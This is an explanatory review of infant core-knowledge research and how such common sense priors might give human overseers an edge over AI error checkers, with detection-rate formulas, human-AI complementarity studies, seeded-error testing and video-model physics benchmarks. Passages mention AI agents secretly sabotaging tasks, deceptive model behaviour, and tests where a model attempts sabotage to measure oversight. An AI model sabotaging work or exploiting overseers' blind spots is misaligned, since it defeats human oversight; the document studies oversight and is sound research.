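# Which human common sense priors give overseers an edge over AI systems

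## What do infants expect of objects, agents and numbers?

People have many common sense expectations that they seldom put into words. They expect that a cup that goes behind a box is still there, that a ball will stop at a wall, and that someone who reaches past one toy to pick up another wanted the second. Psychologists call such an expectation a prior when a person holds it before looking at the evidence at hand, whether it is innate or learned early. Priors matter for AI safety because people check much of what AI systems produce. An overseer is a person who checks a system's output or conduct and can reject or correct it. Overseers may notice an error that violates a common sense expectation when the system that made it, or a second AI system that checks the first, does not.

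Which errors those are depends partly on what people expect and how reliably they expect it. Infants' expectations are useful evidence because one that appears in the first months of life, before language and schooling, is probably shared by nearly every adult who might review an AI system's work.

### The proposed systems

The core knowledge hypothesis of Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard University, holds that humans have early, specialised systems for representing a few basic kinds of thing. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, described four such systems, for objects, agents, number and the geometry of places, and a possible fifth for social partners. They contrasted this proposal with two extremes, a mind with a single general-purpose learning device and a mind with hundreds or thousands of special-purpose ones. Each system has a small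 set of principles and what they call signature limits, characteristic failures that let researchers recognise the same system in a newborn, a monkey or an adult.

Infants expect objects to follow the principles of cohesion (an object moves as a connected, bounded whole), continuity (it moves on a connected, unobstructed path) and contact (objects change each other's motion when and only when they touch). Infants can keep track of only about three objects at a time. They expect agents to pursue goals efficiently and respond to one another, and are not surprised when an agent acts on something without touching it. They do not attribute goals to inanimate things that move.

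By 2024, the list of systems had grown to six (Spelke, *Précis of What Babies Know*). The newest, which Spelke calls the least studied, covers the forms and functions of particular kinds of object, such as trees. The description of the social system also changed. In 2007 it sorted people into "us" and "them", on evidence such as six-month-olds looking longer at a woman who had spoken to them in their native language, whereas in 2024 it concerns beings who share attention and emotion and form lasting relationships. The object principles stayed almost the same over those years, which is one reason to put more weight on them.

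The ages in the table come from these two reviews and, for hidden objects, from Spelke (1994), an earlier argument for initial knowledge. Each is the youngest age these works report for that expectation, so the ability may begin earlier.

| System | Expectation | Youngest age reported | A known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A half-hidden rod whose visible ends move together is one thing | Newborns (with rapid stroboscopic motion) | Four-month-olds do not infer this when the rod stands still |
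| Objects | Things persist and stay solid when out of sight | 3 months | Infants track about three objects at most |
| Agents | Someone who makes things happen acts efficiently and for a goal | 3 months | Infants of this age do not know which goals people usually have |
| Agents | A goal that costs an agent more effort is worth more to it | 10 months | Younger infants understand little of cooperation or shared attention |
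| Number | Sets differ in approximate size | Newborns at a ratio of 3:1, six-month-olds at 2:1 | The system cannot tell close large numbers apart |
| Space | The layout of the walls shows which way one is facing | 18 months | Disoriented toddlers ignore coloured walls and toys |
| Social partners | A character who imitates another deserves a longer look | 4 months | Before about 10 months, infants do not understand gifts |

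The evidence on space comes from older children more because of the test than because of what infants understand. Researchers disorient someone in a room and watch where they search for a hidden object, which young infants can't do because they can't walk. Rats and mice behave like toddlers in this test.

### How researchers measure surprise

Infants cannot say what they expect, so researchers time how long they look. In a violation of expectation experiment, the researcher shows a possible and an impossible event and measures which one holds the infant's gaze longer. Usually the infant first watches some related event again and again until interest drops below a set level, a procedure called habituation. (AI researchers have since borrowed the comparison, with a video model's prediction error in place of looking time.)

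The best-known example is the drawbridge experiment that Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published in 1985. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen, where the screen would hide it as it rose. The screen either stopped when it reached the hidden box (the possible event) or swung through the full half circle as though the box were gone (the impossible event).

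Infants looked longer at the full swing, even though that movement had already bored them and the shortened swing was new. If they had only preferred new movements, they would have looked longer at the shortened swing. In a control condition, no box stood in the screen's path, so both swings were possible, and the infants no longer preferred the full one. To react as they did, the infants had to treat the hidden box as still present and as something a screen cannot pass through.

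Spelke's précis describes two experiments that show how strong and how narrow these expectations are. In one, two objects appeared alternately from behind two screens with a visible gap between them, and no object crossed the gap. When the experimenters removed the screens and revealed only one object, infants looked longer, as they would if they expected objects to travel along connected paths. In the other, Fei Xu and Susan Carey used one wide screen. A toy duck came out on one side and went back, then a child's shoe came out on the other side, and the two were never in view together. Ten-month-olds showed no surprise when the screen was removed to reveal a single object. They had noticed the difference between the duck and the shoe, since they looked longer at those sequences than at sequences with two identical shoes, but they did not use it to count objects. The expectation that a duck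 does not turn into a shoe, which adults take for granted, develops later.

The same method works for agents. Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Spelke showed three-month-olds a person reaching over a barrier for an object that lit up when touched. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier, and the infants looked longer when the person made the same roundabout reach, which was now unnecessary. In control videos, where the object lit up before the hand reached it, infants did not show this effect. Three-month-olds thus seem to expect efficient action from someone they have seen cause a change, but not from a hand they have only seen move.

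### Which findings hold up

The object results have the broadest support. They come from many laboratories and from experiments that measure reaching as well as looking, and Giorgio Vallortigara's group found comparable abilities in newly hatched chicks. Adults show the same pattern. They can attend to three or four separately moving objects at once, and their attention follows cohesion, continuity and contact. Kinzler and Spelke note that the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language lacks most number words, track objects with the same limit. This evidence comes from many fairly small studies rather than one large preregistered replication, and some individual results might well shrink under such a test. But results from such different methods and species seem unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by chance.

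The sense of approximate number is similar. Newborns look longer at an array of shapes when its number roughly matches the number of syllables they are hearing. Later in the first year, infants who see five of ten objects move out from behind a screen look longer if ten are still there. The Mundurukú, another Amazonian group, add and subtract approximate quantities without any schooling in arithmetic. These estimates are coarse at every age. Someone relying on them would notice that a pile had doubled but miss a change from 20 items to 21.

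The evidence that infants evaluate social behaviour has held up less well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character that tried and failed to climb a hill, then one character that helped it up and another that pushed it down. Infants preferred the helper, and the result became standard evidence for an early moral sense. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories of the ManyBabies network, which pools infants from many sites under one preregistered plan. Of the 567 infants analysed, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, about 49% chose the helper, roughly what chance would produce. The paper concludes that this is evidence against the preference in this set-up, and that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or slower to develop.

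Spelke had her own doubts about what the original choice meant. A helper ends the climber's run of failures and frees it to do something new, so an infant might reach for the helper out of curiosity, without judging its motives.

False belief is the other contested case. It is the classic test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want, know and believe. If a woman puts her keys in a drawer and someone moves them while she is out, an observer with theory of mind expects her to look in the drawer. Children pass spoken versions of this test at about age four. Starting in 2005, studies using looking time, anticipatory glances and simple games suggested that infants pass in their second year, and a few suggested that they pass in their first.

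Many of those results have not replicated. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave four such measures to 66 two-year-olds, and the anticipatory looking and interaction tasks did not replicate. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) failed to reproduce the violation of expectation result at 18 months, though they fully replicated a finding that two-year-olds are sensitive to another person's ignorance. Zimmer's 2025 doctoral dissertation describes a survey by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished studies, in which failed and partial replications outnumbered successes whatever the method. In one of the failures, two laboratories repeated an especially influential experiment with some of the original researchers taking part.

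Researchers still disagree about whether infants understand false beliefs. In Woo and Spelke (2022), *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, toddlers watched two agents open boxes for a protagonist who wanted a certain toy, after the toys had switched places. When the agents had seen the switch, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the toy inside. When the agents had not seen the switch, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the toy used to be. That agent meant to help but was wrong about where the toy was, so toddlers who preferred it seem to have been tracking what it believed. *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a reply to defenders of the early findings, calls the question open and asks for a joint study by all sides.

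ManyBabies has since begun one, with researchers from both camps. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, first tested whether viewers distinguish knowledge from ignorance, an easier task than tracking false belief. Their 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, and 703 adults watched an animated chase. The quarry runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, hides in a box at one exit and then moves to the box at the other. In the knowledge condition, the chaser sees all of this. In the ignorance condition, the chaser leaves and comes back only once the quarry is in the second box. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds the researchers record which exit the viewer watches. A viewer who tracks the chaser's knowledge should favour the correct exit in the first condition and neither exit in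 the second.

Adults clearly did so. Toddlers looked towards the quarry's true location in both conditions, and spent a larger share of their time on it when the chaser was ignorant, which nobody had predicted. For the toddlers' first glances, Zimmer reports a Bayes factor (a measure of how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another) of 2.4 in favour of a difference between the conditions, below the team's threshold of 3 for substantial evidence. Since other methods do find sensitivity to knowledge at this age, Zimmer suspects that something in the animation, perhaps its timing or memory demands, confused the toddlers.

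In the same experiment's practice trials, where the chaser just follows the quarry, toddlers looked ahead to the correct exit, with a Bayes factor above 1,000. The starting points and hiding places varied, so toddlers could not do this by learning a fixed route. This large sample therefore supports the claim that toddlers expect an agent to go after what it wants, but not that they expect it, at this age, to act on what it knows.

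### What longer looking means

Critics of violation-of-expectation studies have long argued that infants may be reacting to surface features of the display. Richard Bogartz and others objected to the drawbridge experiment because infants who have not yet lost interest in an event tend to prefer the familiar version to a new one. The screen's full swing was the familiar version, so infants may have looked at it longer because they were still taking in the movement, and the hidden box may have had little effect.

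A second objection comes from *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000), in which two-year-olds failed when asked to search for objects whose final position depended on solidity and support. Yet much younger infants seem to grasp solidity when researchers measure looking time. If a four-month-old knows that a shelf stops a falling ball, we would expect a two-year-old to look for the ball on the shelf.

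Defenders point to the control conditions and to experiments in which the crucial event is hidden. Spelke's 1994 essay sets a strict standard, under which a creature knows something when it systematically uses it to infer what it cannot perceive. In her example, a study by William Ball, infants saw one object go behind a screen and then a second, half-hidden object start to move. With the screen gone, they looked longer, relative to a control group, when the first object stopped short of the second than when the two touched. They had apparently inferred a collision that the display never showed.

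Infants can also show the reverse pattern, acting on an expectation that their looking times don't reveal. According to Kim and Spelke (1999), infants who reach for a moving object aim ahead of it, as inertia requires. But when the object passes behind a screen and reappears in the wrong place, their looking times show no sign that they expect inertia. So neither measure is simply stricter than the other, and looking and acting seem to draw on different things.

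Spelke's present view falls between the two camps. She once held that infants reason about objects much as adults do explicitly, but now says this was wrong. She describes core systems as sitting between perception and belief. They run automatically and without awareness, yet they represent things that can't be seen, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme, and it explains Hood's two-year-olds fairly well. A child may register that an outcome is wrong without being able to use the same principle to plan a search. Even this weaker ability is useful for oversight, because a reviewer looking at a finished video or diagram has to register that something is off but need not have predicted the right outcome.

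### Innate, or learned early?

The case for innateness relies on subjects with almost no experience. Newborns perceive a partly hidden moving rod as one object, and newly hatched chicks show similar abilities. The newborns succeed only when the rod moves in rapid jumps, which suggests that the processing happens in the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old structure below the cortex. In earlier work on depth perception, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk raised rats in the dark and found that they avoided an apparent drop the first time they saw one. Spelke also points to recordings from fetal mice, whose visual system produces activity patterns like those caused by movement through a scene before it has received any images. She guesses that similar activity might rehearse the motion of solid objects before birth.

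Others think fast learning explains more of these expectations. A three-month-old has spent hundreds of waking hours watching things go behind other things. Several expectations also arrive on a schedule that looks like learning. Infants treat the duck and the shoe as two objects only after ten months, and their sense of number sharpens throughout the first year and beyond. Experience shapes some early preferences too. Three-month-olds look longer at faces of their own race, but Kinzler and Spelke note that this depends on the race of the infant's family and of the wider community.

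Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether a machine could learn object physics from what children see. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, they trained V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting missing parts of a video, on 472 hours of footage from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. They then tested it on IntPhys 2, a set of paired possible and impossible clips, and counted an answer as correct when the impossible clip produced the larger prediction error. In December 2025, the model scored 50%, which is chance. A larger version trained on over a million hours of mostly internet video scored 52%, while people score about 96%. The result is evidence against the idea that any capable learner could learn object physics from a child's view of the world. It is not decisive, because the footage is a small sample of what a child sees and leaves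 out what a child feels and does, and because another architecture might learn more from the same hours.

Whether these expectations are innate matters less for oversight than it might seem. Even if evolution supplied them, engineers could supply them to AI systems by other means. Overseers need the expectations to be present and dependable in adults.

### From infants to adult overseers

By that standard, infants' firmest expectations are that objects persist when hidden, hold together, follow connected paths, affect each other by contact and do not pass through one another. The expectation that agents pursue goals efficiently is almost as firm, at least in simple scenes. Infants' rough sense of number and their use of spatial layout are dependable within limits. Their preference for helpers and their grasp of false beliefs are too uncertain to support further conclusions, and they seem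 to have no firm expectation about inertia when they only watch.

Overseers are adults, who differ from infants in what they can track and what they know. *Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) argues that the early systems continue to shape adult thought. Experiments on attention support this, since adults with too much to watch lose track of the finer distinctions between kinds of object but still rely on the core properties. Adults have also learned a great deal that infants lack. They know that ducks do not become shoes, and the 703 adults in the ManyBabies study kept track of what the chaser knew without being told to. A failed replication in toddlers is therefore not evidence that adult reviewers would fail to notice when a character in a story acts on information it never had.

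Adult intuitions can also be wrong. Spelke and colleagues concede in *Early knowledge of object motion* (1994) that adults may misjudge the path of a falling or rebounding ball, and Kinzler and Spelke point out that the core principles fail at the smallest and largest scales that physics studies. Someone who relied on them to check a simulation of subatomic particles would reject correct results. People are also often unaware of the core systems behind their intuitions. In one experiment on spatial layout, disoriented adults searched for a hidden object only in the corners that matched the shape of the room, and many said afterwards that they had just guessed. An overseer may likewise sense that a scene is wrong without being able to say why.

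## When does a human prior give an overseer an edge?

Someone who expects objects to persist will probably notice when a mug in a generated video slides behind a box and never comes out. This gives them an edge only if the AI checker, a model that looks for errors in another model's output, would have let the video through. The overseer must also be able to see the fault, and a reviewer who reads only a text summary of the video would not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists access to the relevant cues separately from the ability to notice them. The expectation also must not lead people to reject sound work that merely looks odd, such as a video of a conjuring trick.

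### Defining the edge

Two rates describe how well any checker performs, human or machine. The hit rate is the share of faulty items it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items it wrongly flags. For one type of error, the edge is the amount by which people's hit rate exceeds the AI checker's when both have the same false alarm rate, f:

edge at f = people's hit rate at f − AI checker's hit rate at f

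The false alarm rate has to match because any checker can raise its hit rate by flagging more. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, reports a less extreme case in which the overseer caught 99% of errors but also rejected 58% of correct recommendations. A test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", in the words of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026).

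In practice, two checkers rarely have the same false alarm rate. Signal detection theory, the standard psychological account of how people tell signals from noise, offers a conversion. It combines the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. If the evidence from sound and faulty items follows two normal curves of equal spread, d′ stays the same when a checker becomes stricter or more lenient. The equation z(hit rate at f) = d′ + z(f) then gives the hit rate at any false alarm rate f.

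In an invented case, an AI checker catches 77% of faulty items with 23% false alarms, and a person catches 95% with 5% false alarms. Their sensitivities are about 1.48 and 3.29. The 18-point difference in hit rates understates the person's edge, because the AI checker also raises more false alarms. If engineers made the AI checker strict enough to flag only 5% of sound items, it would catch about 43% of the faulty ones, so the person's edge at that rate is about 52 points. At a shared rate of 23%, the person would catch more than 99%, an edge of about 22 points. The size of an edge therefore means little without the false alarm rate. The sensible rate to use is the one a team can handle, since someone has to look into each false alarm.

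### Why overall accuracy hides it

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and most verdicts are on sound outputs. Suppose the two checkers above each judge 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. The person judges about 950 correctly and the AI checker about 770. A program that accepts everything judges 900 correctly, so it is more accurate than the AI checker even though it catches no faulty outputs.

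A hit rate that pools every type of error can also hide a person's edge. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and tested several AI reviewers on them. One of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, caught 40.7% of the errors overall, including 53.3% of the numerical errors but only 8.9% of the citation errors. A person with the same false alarm rate who caught 30% of each type would have a lower overall hit rate but still have an edge of about 21 percentage points on citation errors.

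The expectations that infants share with adults apply to a few narrow types of error, which may be a small part of the total. If 5 of the 100 faulty outputs show something physically impossible, an edge of 50 percentage points in catching those adds only 2.5 points to the overall hit rate. Few benchmarks would detect a difference that small. Whether it matters depends on how much harm the five errors would do.

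### What slips past both checks

The edge on its own doesn't tell a team how many errors will get out. When a person and an AI checker both examine every item, and either can reject it, the number is:

errors that slip through = faulty items × AI checker's miss rate × chance that a person misses what the AI checker missed

In the invented case, the AI checker misses 23 of the 100 faulty outputs. If the person is as good on those 23 as on the rest, they miss 5% of them, so both checkers miss about one error. But if their false alarms are unrelated, the two together wrongly flag about 242 of the 900 sound outputs, while the person alone would wrongly flag 45.

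Many teams would rather save labour by having the person review only the outputs that the AI checker flags. The AI checker flags 284 outputs, of which 77 are faulty and 207 sound. The person catches about 73 of the 77 and wrongly rejects about 10 of the sound ones. This cuts the person's reading by more than 70%, but it lets 27 errors through, whereas the same person working alone would have missed 5. Even a perfect reviewer could catch only the 77 faulty outputs that the AI checker flags. This arrangement wastes the person's edge, because people are most useful on the outputs that the AI checker passes, which they never see.

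The last term in the formula depends on how many faulty outputs the person and the AI checker both miss. The person misses five and the checker misses 23. The overlap can range from zero, if the checker caught all five of the person's misses, to five, if it caught none of them.

| Errors that slip through, of 100 | No shared misses | Unrelated misses | All the person's misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
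| Person alone checks everything | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both check everything, either can reject | 0 | about 1 | 5 |
| Person sees only what the AI checker flags | 28 | about 27 | 23 |

With full overlap, the AI checker catches only what the person would have caught anyway. Overlap also slightly helps the arrangement that wastes the edge, because the person then never sees the items they would get wrong.

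This calculation comes from reliability engineering. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied it to specialists who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious features. They write the chance that both miss a feature as the product of the two miss rates plus their covariance, which is positive when cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Two checkers can share misses in this way even if they never see each other's verdicts.

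They therefore recommend calculating separately for each class of case, and their illustrative numbers show why. When the software has missed a cancer, the reader misses it too in 18% of easy cases and 90% of difficult ones. If a tenth of cancers are difficult, the two together miss about 4.8% of all cancers, while multiplying their average miss rates gives about 2.0%. (Part of the excess arises because the reader in this model sees the software's marks and may be swayed by them.)

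For common sense priors, this suggests looking at why the AI checker fails. If it fails because it lacks a strong prior that objects persist, people should catch most of what it misses, since they don't share that weakness. But if the object was small, blurred and on screen for a quarter of a second, people will often miss it too.

### How far people and models share their misses

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) compares which items people and an AI model judge correctly. The study collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets, including factual claims, unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive behaviour by models. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on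 15.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when they differed would have given an accuracy of 78.0%.

On the items that Sonnet got wrong, however, people were right only 36.7% of the time. Putting people's overall accuracy of 62.5% into the formula would therefore predict far more rescues than they made. Even so, people were a better second check than another model. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Cases where only people were right made up a relatively large share of the deception items, while on bias and fairness the model more often corrected the people. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so all these figures describe tasks that are hard for models.

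An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), found less to gain from combining human and AI answers. Members of the public were right on 49.9% of items, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 68.9%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. Choosing between their answers based on how confident each was raised accuracy to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to confirm this 0.4-point gain over the model alone.

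Xu and colleagues read through the cases where people and the model disagreed and found that each caught different things. In one dataset, where an AI agent may secretly sabotage its task, people spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model found sabotage hidden in routine operations. A human edge would produce this kind of pattern, but the evidence is qualitative and doesn't compare hit rates at the same false alarm rate.

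Exploiting such differences has proved hard. In the deception datasets, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it could not be used to decide when to ask a person. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even with the best rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. They also had a language model route items by their content, using patterns of human advantage from the earlier study. This recovered more human corrections than one of the confidence measures did, but overrode more correct AI answers. Results were better in fact-checking, where Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than relying on either alone.

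*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether prompts could make a model err differently from people on predictions, where human and model errors tend to go in the same direction. It prompted models to correct for human mistakes, to argue against the human's reasons or to rely on different information. The correlation between human and model errors changed from positive to negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. For now, a team has to look for types of error where humans and models already overlap little.

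### What happens when people and AI work together

The largest body of evidence on combined judgement comes from experiments that tested a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

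On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In a typical experiment, giving the whole task to the better performer would have worked better than combining them.

The average combines two opposite patterns. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI outperformed people. Both patterns appeared in one of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, in two tasks with the same set-up and an equally accurate AI. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

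Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits with theory. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that someone who weighs an AI's signal perfectly can never do worse for having it, although the signal helps less if it overlaps with what they already know. In that model, losses arise only when people misuse the advice, for instance by relying on it too much.

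This is fairly encouraging for common sense errors, since people should know when they have seen a mug vanish. But it carries over only to a limited extent, because the meta-analysis sorted experiments by who was better at the whole task, and people can have an edge on one type of error even when the AI is better overall. Also, in over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about arrangements in which either party can reject an item independently. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against judging by average accuracy where rare errors have very serious consequences. In such cases, they write, it may be worth keeping people involved even if the AI is more accurate and cheaper.

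The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, uses AI agents to find new experiments on generative AI and extract their results, updating its estimates as studies appear. In the run of October 26, 2026, combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed this comparison). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This supports assigning people the error types on which they have an edge, but the finding is exploratory, and those experiments may also differ from the others in other ways.

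*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that judgments are more accurate when people and AI judge independently and someone combines their verdicts afterwards than when people are given the AI's advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether they had been right. Most experiments gave no such feedback, and neither does most real reviewing, where nobody finds out about the errors that got through.

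### Measuring an edge with seeded errors

A team cannot count the errors that everyone missed, but it can measure how often reviewers catch seeded errors, which are known faults planted among the items under review. Airports have long done this by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real baggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this, and that at many airports screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The projected images also give screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

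To measure an edge, the team should have people and the AI checker judge the same items without seeing each other's verdicts. The items should include sound outputs that look surprising, such as the conjuring trick, or the false alarm rate will come out too low. The team then converts both hit rates to a common false alarm rate and counts the seeded errors that both missed. If someone catches all 20 errors, z becomes infinite, so the usual correction adds half an error to the hits and one to the total, giving 20.5 out of 21. *Beyond Accuracy* also checks whether an overseer who rejects a faulty item names the actual fault, since a generally suspicious overseer will sometimes be right by accident. People can't always explain a correct intuition, so this test needs care when applied to them.

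Comparisons of this kind are still uncommon. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes one by Gertz and colleagues, who planted omissions, left-right confusions and other errors in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and GPT-4, now several generations old, caught 82.7%. Those figures can't establish that the radiologists had an edge without the false alarm rates.

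The number of seeded errors matters more than teams might expect. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size calculations, gives the formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

n per group = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling a hit rate of 95% from one of 85% takes about 140 seeded errors per group. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, which applies the same formula to surgical trials, gives 433 per group for rates of 5% and 10%, the same number needed to tell a hit rate of 95% from 90%. These numbers apply to each type of error separately. If both checkers judge the same items, the team can use a paired test, which needs fewer errors when the two tend to miss the same ones.

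Measuring the overlap between human and AI misses takes a larger sample. If an AI checker misses 23% of 140 seeded errors, only about 32 errors remain for testing how well people catch what it missed. If people miss two of those 32, their true miss rate on such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. In the invented case, that range runs from almost no shared misses to almost complete overlap.

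Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. In the airport study, 51 screeners rated a sample of the projected images and judged that 34% had a visible artefact or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers, and an audit of 50 found that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. Such flaws usually make errors easier to catch, and they distort the measured edge if the overseer notices them more or less often than the AI system does. For video, a team can reduce the problem by running the error-free clips through the same editing software as the faulty ones.

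Errors can also be too easy for other reasons. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, after discarding a first set because the models caught nearly all of them. In the final version, the best single system, GPT-5.5 in June 2026, caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. A human edge over one AI checker may therefore disappear when a team runs several, so the fair comparison is with the best set of checkers the team could run. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak did not test human reviewers or measure false alarms, so we don't yet know whether people have an edge on omissions.

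Regulators have reason to want such measurements, since the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take more resources. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers have a model attempt sabotage in a controlled setting and report the share of attempts their oversight catches, overall and by task category. A team needs the results by category to find an edge.

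The frequency of seeded errors is the hardest thing to get right. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is one reason airports add artificial ones. A test in which every fifth item is faulty will therefore probably overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work. But at a more realistic rate of one seeded error per 100 outputs, collecting 140 seeded errors takes 14,000 reviews.

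## How is intuitive physics tested in machines, and what do high scores show?

Whether people have an edge over an AI checker depends on its hit rate as much as on theirs. For physical impossibilities, much of the evidence about machines comes from benchmarks modelled on the infant experiments. In early 2025 a video model scored 98% on IntPhys, one of these benchmarks, which suggested that people might soon have little to add. In November 2026 researchers at Meta reported a score of 99.8% on the same benchmark from a program that does not represent objects.

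### From prediction error to a surprise score

Much of the research uses V-JEPA, a video prediction model from Meta with no language interface. In training, large blocks of a video are hidden, and V-JEPA predicts a representation of each hidden patch rather than its pixels. A representation is a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from a small patch of video. Training favours representations that can be predicted from the rest of the video, so they tend to keep information such as an object's position and drop fine visual detail.

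Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA without training it on any of the test material. For IntPhys they used windows of 16 frames, about two seconds of video. The encoder processes the first few frames (the context), and the model predicts the representation of the rest. The encoder then processes what actually followed, and the surprise score is the distance between the two:

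surprise at time t = ‖predicted representation of the next M frames − their actual representation‖₁

The bars and the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The window then moves forward by two frames and the calculation repeats. The researchers either average the scores over the whole clip or take the highest one. They score a possible clip and its impossible twin this way, and count the pair as correct if the impossible clip has the higher score.

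The differences in surprise that decide a pair are small. For clips about object permanence, an appendix to the paper lists an average surprise of about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones. The gap within a pair averages 0.008, less than the normal variation between clips (a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016). The method therefore works only if the two clips in a pair match in everything except the physics, because any other difference that makes one slightly harder to predict can decide the result.

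### The case that physics can be learned from video

Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) designed the benchmark in *IntPhys 2019* with this danger in mind. In a typical scene, a screen rises in front of some objects and then drops. They made two possible clips of the scene, one with a single object and one with two. They then joined the beginning of each clip to the end of the other, so that one object became two behind the screen, or two became one. Each frame of an impossible clip therefore also appears in a possible clip, and only the order of events shows that the clip is impossible. Two further sets of clips show objects that change shape and objects that jump from place to place. Some violations happen in plain view and others behind a screen. Riochet and colleagues described the benchmark as "free of bias".

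V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP, a simulated benchmark with a wider range of physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. Untrained copies of the network scored about 51% on IntPhys. A model that predicts pixels and two multimodal models of the time, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, scored roughly the same as the untrained copies.

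Garrido and colleagues concluded that core knowledge doesn't have to be built into a machine. Some earlier systems relied on hand-coded representations of objects in three-dimensional space, whereas V-JEPA had only a general learning task and ordinary videos. A version trained on only 128 hours of distinct footage, mostly people demonstrating how to do things, still scored above 70% on each IntPhys principle. The conclusion is about what machines need, so it would hold even if infants' expectations turned out to be innate.

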